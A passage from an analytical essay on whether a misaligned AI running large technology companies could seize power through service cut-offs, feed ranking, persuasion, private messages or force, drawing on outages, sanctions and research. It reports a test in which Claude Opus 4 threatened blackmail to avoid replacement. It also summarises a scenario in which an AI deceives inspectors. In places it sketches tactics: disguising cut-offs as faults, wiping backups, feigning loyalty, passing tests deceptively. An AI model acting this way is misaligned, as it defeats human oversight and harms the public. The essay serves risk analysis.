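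The developer can also influence the cloud provider. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which featured in the disputed AWS interruption, ran on Anthropic's Claude models when it launched. A misaligned model could therefore work on a cloud provider's systems even if its developer owned no part of them. But it would have only the permissions that Amazon's engineers gave it, and Amazon could replace it with another model.

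### Companies that own several layers

Google has Android, YouTube, Gmail, the third-largest cloud business and its own AI models. Its Gemini app has reached a billion users. Google also designs its own AI chips, and IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it has agreed to supply them through Oracle as well. Microsoft has both Windows and the second-largest cloud business, and it provides the email, document and login systems of a great many workplaces. An AI with enough control of Microsoft could lock an organisation's staff out of their computers, email and servers at the same time.

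SpaceX joined this group recently. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025 and that SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX now owns rockets, Starlink, X, the Grok chatbot and very large AI data centres. Europa Press' *SpaceX bate previsiones con un beneficio de 3.926 millones* (2026) reports that it also owns the coding tool Cursor. The SpaceX filing put Musk's share of the votes after the stock market listing at about 82 per cent, so one man can outvote all the other shareholders, as at Meta.

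This collection is easy to overrate. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that 200 companies in the S&P 500 index had more revenue than SpaceX in 2025. Synergy puts SpaceX's share of the cloud market at 3 per cent, and the company has neither a widely used operating system nor a major card network. But it is growing so fast that such comparisons soon go out of date. Its AI division's revenue was $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and about nine times that in the third.

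A customer who depends on one company for several services finds it harder to leave. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that customers who have built their data, security and staff training around one company's products face large costs if they switch. He also warns that competing AI models may run on the same cloud, so a government that buys from three AI firms to spread its risk may still depend on one cloud provider.

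However, a company's ownership of several layers would not by itself give a misaligned AI control of them all, because different teams hold different permissions and signing keys. Google's Android engineers cannot ordinarily delete a cloud customer's servers, and the people who run X do not steer satellites. The AI would have to get past these internal boundaries or control managers senior enough to order them removed.

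### Do these companies rival states?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in a 2021 essay, *The Technopolar Moment*, that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space, where they set the rules and governments struggle to keep up. In *Cloud Empires* (2022), the economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta reaches a similar view from the history of online marketplaces. These businesses began by matching buyers with sellers, then found they also had to punish fraud, settle disputes and enforce agreements. States had long done this work, but users cannot vote the companies out. Marciniak calls this "private governance" and considers it most dangerous when a service is important and hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and cannot be effectively reviewed.

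The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman see the companies more as instruments of states. In their theory of "weaponized interdependence", when the world's money and data pass through a few central points, the governments with legal power over those points can spy on others or shut them out. American law, for example, can require an American cloud provider to hand over data it stores abroad. In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford treats the United States, China and the European Union as the powers that matter, each with its own way of governing technology companies. She describes real struggles between companies and governments, but does not think governments have lost them.

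Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, review much of this literature and object that it too often treats power between states and companies as zero-sum. States subsidise their technology companies and shield them from competition law, and the companies provide surveillance and military technology in return. Singh and Reuel also cite the researcher Susana Coroado's view that large technology companies will probably not replace states but may become rich enough to capture or ignore them.

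Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ruling. Lehdonvirta is persuasive about ordinary life online, where a seller banned from Amazon's marketplace has little hope of help from a court. Farrell, Newman and Bradford are more persuasive about direct conflicts over something a government considers vital. China's exclusion of Meta and Google is good evidence for their view, because it shows that a company needs a government's permission to reach people in its country. It is weaker evidence about countries without their own equivalents of WeChat or UnionPay, where the government could exclude a company but would have little to replace it with.

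Farrell and Newman's argument depends on companies obeying their home governments. They usually do, because the people who run them can be fined or imprisoned. A misaligned AI would not fear prison, but it would still need those people, or at least their signatures, for as long as it worked through a lawful company.

### What no single company controls

No company has much more than a quarter of the world's cloud business, and none dominates all of the services described here. An AI that captured AWS would have no authority over Visa's network or Microsoft's updates. It could attack them from outside, but it would have to get past their security staff like any other intruder.

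The companies also depend on other suppliers. Most use AI chips from Nvidia, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. They usually get electricity from a grid that someone else runs. Even Alphabet bought more computing from other firms in 2026 to meet its customers' demand, according to *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (Qian, 2026).

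China is the biggest gap in these companies' reach. It has 1.4 billion people, about a sixth of the world's economic output, and domestic companies in nearly every one of these industries. No American company could disable China by withdrawing its services, and no Chinese company could disable the United States that way. In most countries, cash, much industrial machinery and the most sensitive military networks also can't be reached by remote command. But an offline network can still have a commercial operator. AWS, for example, runs isolated data centres for American intelligence agencies.

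An AI model can be available more widely than any one company's cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together hold 61 per cent of the cloud market, all sell access to Claude through their clouds. But selling a model through a cloud does not give it authority over that cloud's control plane.

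## How much could be forced by cutting off services?

A company that runs an essential service can threaten a cut-off, meaning the deliberate withdrawal of the service from a person, firm or country. A cut-off needs no soldiers and can take effect in seconds. Governments that depend on the service might do as the company asks to keep it. But most of the evidence concerns how badly a cut-off would hurt them, which is a separate question from whether they would give in.

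### Three accidents

Accidental outages show what the loss of a service does when nobody intends it and nobody is making demands.

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of hacking. It loads early when Windows starts and has deep access to the system, so a serious error in it can crash the computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules that told Falcon to check a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that its tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in 21st place. The company did not release the rules in stages. It withdrew them after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but by then they had reached about 8.5 million Windows computers. Someone had to repair each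 one by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations back online.

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began when an automated program deleted the network addresses that software uses to find DynamoDB, one of AWS's database services, in the Northern Virginia region. Two copies of the program were running. One was late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and the other then deleted the old list as obsolete. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) shows that engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the whole outage lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that starts new servers relied on DynamoDB to keep track of AWS's physical machines. It stalled when it tried to regain contact with all of them, and AWS had no established procedure for fixing that.

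Microsoft 365, which provides email, chat and document storage to many workplaces, failed for 23 hours and 50 minutes on 12–13 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that connect users to their email. The defect had existed since July, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. It caused problems only when peak North American demand coincided with reduced capacity and extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. As servers stopped responding, automatic systems sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. Once North America ran out of capacity, the traffic moved to other regions and overloaded them. Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI tools caused the outage.

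The CrowdStrike update disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500 and cost those companies about $5.4 billion, according to an insurer's estimate in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, while its rivals recovered sooner (Rogelberg, *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*, 2024). Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. At least 239 of the 1,098 affected services dealt directly with patients. Most hospital services came back within six hours. The study measured whether systems responded over the internet, so it does not show how many patients were harmed.

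The Microsoft outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals, and cites an estimate of $7 billion in worldwide losses. Some of the failures were indirect. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for two days because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. Worcestershire County Council's social-care portals kept running, but users could not log in because they also needed an emailed code.

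However, no government stopped governing. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) describes councils, schools and Parliament switching to the telephone and other channels. Some NHS staff used paper records. Britain's Supreme Court could not receive emails, but its case portal still worked, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Germany's federal agencies, its national railway and Frankfurt airport initially reported no restrictions, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Microsoft-Panne* (2026). In the AWS outage, servers already running kept running, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could use those.

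These accidents probably understate what a misaligned AI could do in a deliberate attack. In all three, the company wanted to restore its service and had engineers working on it. Microsoft sent hundreds of its own engineers to help CrowdStrike's customers, according to its *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). An AI in control of the provider could prolong an outage by obstructing repairs and deleting the backups. A hospital can get by on telephones and paper for a day, but much less well for a month. The AI could also choose the worst possible moment and shut down several services at once, including those that customers would fall back on.

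### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink over Ukraine in February 2022, hours after a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for it. The army soon relied on it to communicate and to fly drones. That September, Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for a naval drone attack on Russia's fleet. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage there, then corrected himself, saying there had been none.

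In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious case. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had instructed staff in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive. Ukrainian troops lost communications, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

If Reuters is right, one executive halted a Ukrainian military operation, and the army had no substitute service ready. But he did not change Ukraine's goals. Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet with naval drones in October and retook the city of Kherson in November.

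Russian troops also used Starlink, on terminals bought through intermediaries. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to block every terminal in the country that was not on an approved list. Russian units lost their connections within days and fell back on radio links, cables and Russian satellite equipment, which were generally slower or harder to move. Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres over five days in the middle of that month, according to AFP's calculation from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute thought the block had probably helped, but Russia went on fighting.

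### Visa and Mastercard in Russia

On 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard announced that they would suspend operations in Russia. The companies made the decision themselves, although many Russian banks were already under sanctions and Ukraine's president had asked for the suspension. Each company earned about 4 per cent of its revenue from Russia.

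Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad, and those issued abroad stopped working in Russia. But Russians could still use their existing cards at home, because Russia's state-owned card system processed the payments. The central bank told banks to keep honouring the cards after they expired.

Russia had this system because of an earlier cut-off. In 2014, after it annexed Crimea, the two networks stopped serving several Russian banks that were under American sanctions. Russia responded with a law that moved domestic processing to a national system. The move took about a year and was complete before the much larger withdrawal. Russians travelling abroad were worse off because few countries accepted Mir, the national card, and some foreign banks dropped it in September 2022 after the United States threatened them with sanctions. Neither the withdrawal nor the pressure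 on Mir persuaded Russia to end the war.

### Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's investigation of Israel. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft gave a narrower account than many later retellings, saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. In both accounts Khan lost his access, but it is unclear from them whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

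Khan found another email provider quickly. Replacing Microsoft across the whole court takes longer. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the ICC planned to switch to openDesk, a German office software package. The court did not withdraw its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister.

The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025 because the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts, although neither Indian nor American law required this. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the accounts about eight days after suspending them. Rosneft kept its stake, and Nayara continued to refine Russian oil.

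### Harm, prevention and obedience

None of these targets gave up the policy that led to its cut-off. These cases do not settle whether dependence gives a company the power to compel, because the companies were mostly not trying to compel anyone. They were following sanctions, staying out of a war or helping one side fight it, and they did not offer to restore the service in return for a concession.

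In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from hurting someone until he hands it over. An outage meets none of the conditions needed for hurting to work: the victim must know what the attacker wants, expect the pain to continue if he refuses, and believe it will stop if he agrees.

A cut-off can also stop people from acting without making them obey. According to Reuters, the troops near Beryslav could not coordinate their attack after they lost Starlink. Prevention may be more useful to a misaligned AI than obedience, because it does not require anyone to give in. If the AI could keep ministries and police forces from communicating for the few days in which they might have stopped it, their refusal to cooperate would not matter. But prevention lasts only until the target finds another way to communicate, so the AI would have to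 achieve something permanent in the meantime.

Other cases did involve explicit demands, and some succeeded. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia because of a planned law that would make it pay publishers. It also blocked the pages of health departments and emergency services, which it said was a mistake. Within a week the government agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook restored the news. Australia still passed the amended law.

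Criminals routinely lock up computer systems and demand a ransom to restore them. In 2024 hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid them $22 million, but services still took weeks to recover. In April 2022 hackers attacked Costa Rica's government, and its tax and customs systems were down for about two months. The hackers demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and called on people to overthrow the government. Costa Rica declared a national emergency and did not pay.

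The best evidence that cutting off services can force compliance comes from the actions of a state. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, including access to some commercial satellite images. About a week later, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help. Ukraine had no good substitute for that help, could meet the demand without surrendering, and could see that help would resume if it agreed. But besides data, Ukraine was losing weapons, which no technology company could have withheld.

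Research on economic sanctions suggests that they succeed more often when the demand is smaller. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged about a third of roughly 200 cases at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy and about 30 per cent when it was a major one. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition of their data and accepted only 5 of 115 cases as successes, because in many of the others force had decided the outcome or the target had not really conceded. Neither estimate suggests that economic pressure reliably makes governments give up what they value most.

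Asking a government to give up its power is about as large a demand as anyone could make, so an AI would do better to ask for many small things, such as a permit for a data centre, a weaker inspection rule, or a contract to run the tax system. The government might reasonably decide that refusing any one of these isn't worth a shutdown of services, and end up giving away far more than it would have agreed to at once. This seems the most plausible way to turn dependence into lasting power, but it would work only if each concession left the government less able to refuse the next.

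### Threats and repeated use

A successful threat never has to be carried out, so it may leave no public record. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that this biases studies of sanctions, because targets that are willing to concede often do so before the sanctions begin. A list of actual service cut-offs has the same bias, since it consists mostly of cases in which nobody made a threat or the threat failed. Governments may have given way to technology companies in private.

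It is hard to judge how much a threat to cut off a service achieves. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off its access to Starlink. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed a deal in April, but it also wanted American weapons and political support, so nobody can say how much the reported Starlink threat contributed.

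A threat to cut off a service loses force once the company carries it out. While the service is running, the government has something to lose by refusing the company's demands. Once the service is gone, the government has to build or buy a replacement anyway, and each week of work on the replacement makes giving in less attractive. The company can still offer to restore the service, but the offer matters less once the government has learned to do without it.

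Each cut-off also warns other customers. Russia spent the eight years after 2014 preparing for the next cut-off by Visa and Mastercard, and the ICC began replacing its Microsoft software even though Microsoft says it never withdrew that software from the court. When Facebook's parent, Meta, blocked news in Canada in 2023 over a law like Australia's, Canada put the law into effect anyway. A misaligned AI's first large cut-off would probably be much more effective than its second.

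People react less strongly to accidents. InfoQ (2025) describes AWS customers discussing backups in other regions, or leaving the public cloud altogether, after the October outage. But businesses spent more on the cloud in the following year, largely because of AI. CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules in stages and let customers choose when to install them. These changes make the same accident less likely, but customers still depend on the company. An AI that could disguise a cut-off as a fault might therefore cut off services several times before customers began to leave. It could not also make an open threat, because the target would then know that the faults were deliberate.

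### A worldwide cut-off

The largest cut-off a company could threaten is to stop serving everyone, which would be very expensive for the company. AWS takes in about $475 million a day, according to Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon could survive losing a few days' income much more easily than losing its customers, who would have good reason to leave for good once they could.

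A shutdown would also cut off many of the company's own suppliers and banks, which use the same cloud services. The longer it lasted, the more likely it would be to interrupt the deliveries that keep the data centres running.

A worldwide cut-off would also unite governments that normally disagree. If a company cut off one small country, other governments might stay out of the dispute to avoid risking their own service, but if it cut off every country, they would have no service left to protect. Many would have the company's buildings, bank accounts or senior staff within their jurisdiction.

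These consequences make the threat almost unbelievable coming from shareholders, who own the company for its future income, or managers, who do not want to go to prison. A misaligned AI might value the company only as a tool. If it had already moved copies of itself and enough money and computers elsewhere, it could do without the company. It might also carry out the threat if it expected to be shut down soon, since it would then lose the company whatever it did.

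Until that point, the AI might be more cautious than the shareholders, because they usually own other investments and it may have only one base. A worldwide cut-off would put that base at risk when the AI most needed it.

Not caring about profit would help the AI bargain only if governments knew it didn't care. A threat that appeared to come from the company's managers would look like a bluff, since carrying it out would ruin them. If the AI revealed that it was in charge, the threat would be more credible, but governments would then know they were dealing with a misaligned AI. To give in, they would have to leave the AI in control of the service and trust it to restore access and make no further demands.

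## Could control of feeds, assistants and messages win political power?

A government that gives in to a threat may go back on its word once the danger has passed, because it still wants something else. Persuasion avoids that problem if it works, because voters or ministers come to want what the AI wants. A misaligned AI in charge of the right company could gain influence by ranking what people see on social media, advising them individually through an AI assistant, and learning what officials and their rivals say in private. Researchers have tested feeds and conversations on ordinary people, but nobody has tested whether any of these three methods can win control of a government.

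### Ranking what people see

A social network has far more posts than anyone can read, so its software predicts which ones will hold each user's attention and shows those first. Whoever controls the software can change how it ranks posts, for example to promote a candidate.

In 2020 Meta let outside academics study how its feeds affected users during the American presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months these users spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds on Facebook. But the users' political knowledge, views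 on issues and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down some users' feeds, cutting their share of the feed from about 54 to 36 per cent. After up to three months, they found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of the population past about 5 per cent of other people.

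An important weakness of the studies is that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, and estimate that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared their newest-first feed with an unusually cautious version of the normal one, and did not report the changes. The public still does not know exactly when Meta made most of them or what each one did. This secrecy would be useful to a misaligned AI, because a company can change what a whole country reads without telling even the academics studying it.

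Later experiments on X did not need the company's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025) reports on 1,256 American users who took part for ten days in the summer of 2024. For seven of those days, a browser extension rearranged their feeds, using a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Users who saw about 90 per cent fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw about 11 extra a day felt 2.5 degrees colder. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

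Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all the policy and news questions, the shift towards conservative views was 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not change. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift.

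Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other users. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the others in ways the survey missed. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, the 2020 studies came too late to detect the main effect, because their participants had already used Facebook's algorithm for years. An AI's influence over a feed could then also outlast its control of the company.

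None of these experiments tested a determined attempt to put someone in power. X's algorithm also promotes entertainment and popular posts, and it favoured right-wing content as early as 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. An AI that aimed directly at a political result could probably do more. It could also change everyone's feed at once, which might influence what newspapers cover and what candidates talk about. But it would face opponents with their own advertising, activists and broadcasters, which the researchers did not.

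### Conversation and advice

An assistant can answer a person's objections, which a feed cannot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in four experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

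The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI, they still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

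The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

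Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation, about four and a half months later, was too small to detect.

Giving away a few pence is also far easier than giving up the power to regulate a company. Hackenburg and colleagues tested strangers in paid surveys, and note that it would be hard to get 14 minutes of a person's attention elsewhere. An assistant can get attention more easily because its users come to it for help. It is unknown whether many conversations would together produce a lasting change.

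They also suggest that an AI's supplier could tilt a political contest, even if both sides had equal access to it, by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. A misaligned AI could do this less openly by giving one candidate a slightly worse speech or leaving the best option out of a minister's briefing. Some politicians already ask AI for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French rival, for a second opinion.

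Bad advice is hard to spot when the problem is what it leaves out. However, ministers also have human advisers and may use assistants from several companies. Outsiders can also test an assistant by asking it the same question on behalf of different parties and comparing the answers, although an AI that recognised the test could behave well until it ended.

### Private messages

A company that can read officials' unencrypted email might learn that an agency is planning an inspection, which legislators are undecided, or who has something to hide. An AI could use this information to prepare for the inspection, write a better argument for each legislator, or blackmail someone.

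Current models can work out how to use private information as leverage. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs in one version of the test. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

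Blackmail is also risky for the blackmailer. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings of his private life and a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself, but he continued his work. An official who refused an AI's demand could go to the police with evidence that someone was reading government mail. An AI might therefore prefer to use what it knew without making threats.

Peru shows more fully how secrets and media control can work together. In the 1990s its intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and secretly filmed many of the deals. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that he typically paid a television owner about a hundred times what he paid a politician, and concluded that television was the strongest check on his power. In September 2000 a small cable channel he did not control broadcast one of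 his videos. That one leak was enough to end his power, and President Alberto Fujimori's government fell about two months later. Montesinos had run much of the country this way for years, but he began with an intelligence service and allies in the army.

### From opinions to a government

Small changes in opinion can decide an election. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by a total of about 43,000 votes. Without those three states, he would have tied with Trump in the electoral college. An AI able to move even 1 per cent of voters there could have changed the result.

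But to take power, an AI needs more than a narrow win for one of the existing candidates. The winner has to do what the AI wants, either knowingly or because the AI controls the advice he receives. Legislators, courts and civil servants who do not owe their jobs to the AI have to cooperate with him, and the arrangement has to survive later elections. The AI would then have to repeat this in other countries, including China, which blocks the main American platforms and does not choose its leaders in competitive elections. The experiments on feeds and conversation address only the first step, helping a candidate win, and they mostly measured opinions rather than votes.

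### A chief executive's rise to power

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a scenario Alex Kastner developed with the AI Futures Project, describes how the later steps might happen. It uses the same fictional company, OpenBrain, as the group's *AI 2027*. The AI obeys only the company's chief executive.

The scenario makes four main assumptions: developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what those goals are, one company and one country are far ahead of the rest, and the head of that company wants power. Kastner admits that the first two are in tension, since it is hard for developers to be sure they gave an AI the right goals if nobody can inspect them.

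In August 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive has the company's AI secretly train its successors to be loyal to him. The US government sets up a committee to oversee the company, but the committee takes advice from the same AI. By early 2028 the AI, now called Agent-5, has helped persuade the government to combine the country's AI computing into one project. When rival companies demand an inspection, Agent-5 deceives the inspectors.

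Agent-5 then writes the chief executive's speeches, tells him what to post online and advises him on his appearance. It does the same for other ambitious people, but less well, and it sabotages his rivals at important moments. It runs the feeds of most social networks or writes the code for them, and slightly favours positive stories about him. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He then gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people, until foreign diplomats negotiate with him before they see the president.

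Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, provided that AI itself does not take over first, but these are personal guesses. The scenario is a poor test of whether persuasion alone can win power, because by the time the chief executive enters the White House, Agent-5 has already hidden weaknesses in the military's autonomous weapons that he could probably use for a coup. He also takes power through the American presidency, so the scenario is not an example of a company ruling without a state.

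A misaligned AI could follow much the same plan by pretending to be loyal. According to the scenario's closing notes, an obedient AI helping a chief executive seize power would look the same from outside as one exploiting him and planning to betray him later.

### Would subtle steering be enough?

In the online discussion of the scenario, one commenter doubted that such slight interference could achieve so much. He guessed that it would multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 per cent, and a chance of 10 per cent to just over half. In the second case, though, the secret loyalty would hardly be the main thing to worry about.

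The commenter argued that many people compete for power at any time, so changing who wins takes forceful action, which the losers would notice. He did not think TikTok could ever have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power by adjusting its feed. An AI that interfered more openly would need a large operation to discredit its critics, which is a different plan from the one Kastner describes.

Romania's 2024 presidential election suggests that a social media feed might help an outsider do far better than expected, but also that the state can react before he takes office. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round after a surge of support on TikTok. The intelligence services reported signs of a coordinated campaign, the constitutional court annulled the vote, and the authorities later barred him from the new election. How much TikTok contributed to his result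 is still disputed.

Kastner replied that Agent-5 would be much better at politics than any person. He added that a top human politician's ability might be enough if the AI also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over them. The commenter, who had assumed a weaker AI, accepted that one as capable as *AI 2027* describes would probably succeed, although he remained unsure how much it could do. Another participant objected that there is evidence of AI nudging large groups of people, but not of AI getting particular individuals to take particular actions.

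The dispute therefore depends largely on how much extra political skill can achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI already beats expert debaters in text, yet the effect on opinion was modest and mostly wore off. A far more capable AI might be much more persuasive, but it would still face officials whose careers and convictions gave them reason to refuse. Kastner's reply is more convincing for a body like the scenario's oversight committee, where a few people make the decision and most of them rely on the same AI, than for an election with millions of voters and hostile newspapers.

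A misaligned AI could also try to stop a law that threatened its base, which would be much easier than installing a ruler. In January 2012 Google and Wikipedia urged Americans to oppose two bills against online piracy. Google said more than 7 million people signed its petition, and Congress shelved both bills within days. Both organizations campaigned openly, and many of their users had their own reasons to dislike the bills. An AI could choose issues on which people already agreed with it, though it would have to win again whenever a government proposed the law again.

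## Could a company make up for having no army?

Even if a company threatens or persuades governments, they still have police and soldiers, whom they can send to shut down its data centres and arrest its directors. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within its territory. If he was right, a company's power over accounts, payments and news feeds lasts only as long as states let its computers run.

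This objection holds even if the AI outwits the government. The AI might win every argument with ministers and find a flaw in every law, but soldiers ordered to disconnect a building don't have to debate with it. The company's guards are unlikely to stop them, since guards are ordinary employees who would go to prison for shooting at soldiers or police. Force is also more decisive than cutting off a service. A government can hold out while it looks for a substitute, but a company that has lost its data centres has no services left to withdraw.

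Distance is the main limit on a government's use of force. In July 2013, under pressure from the British government, staff at the Guardian newspaper destroyed computers that held files leaked by Edward Snowden, while two technicians from the intelligence agency GCHQ watched. The newspaper had copies of the files in the United States and went on publishing. An AI could also keep copies of itself abroad, and several governments might then have to act together to shut them down. But a copy on a rented server has none of the company's customers, staff or control over other people's systems, so without the main sites the AI would still lose most of what made the company worth capturing.

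A company might try to make up for having no army by raising troops, having AI build or capture weapons, or growing so large that no government could resist it.

### The East India Company

Companies have had armies before, and the largest belonged to the English East India Company, which was chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its first soldiers were a handful of guards at its trading posts, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. Their numbers grew from the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops with European weapons and training defeated nearly 40,000 opponents. The next year, the weakened Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province.

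Within a few years, the East India Company was effectively ruling Bengal with 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers, according to Open Magazine's *The First Predator*. Taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 the Company had 260,000 men. World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company* describes its navy, the Bombay Marine. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two thirds of the subcontinent.

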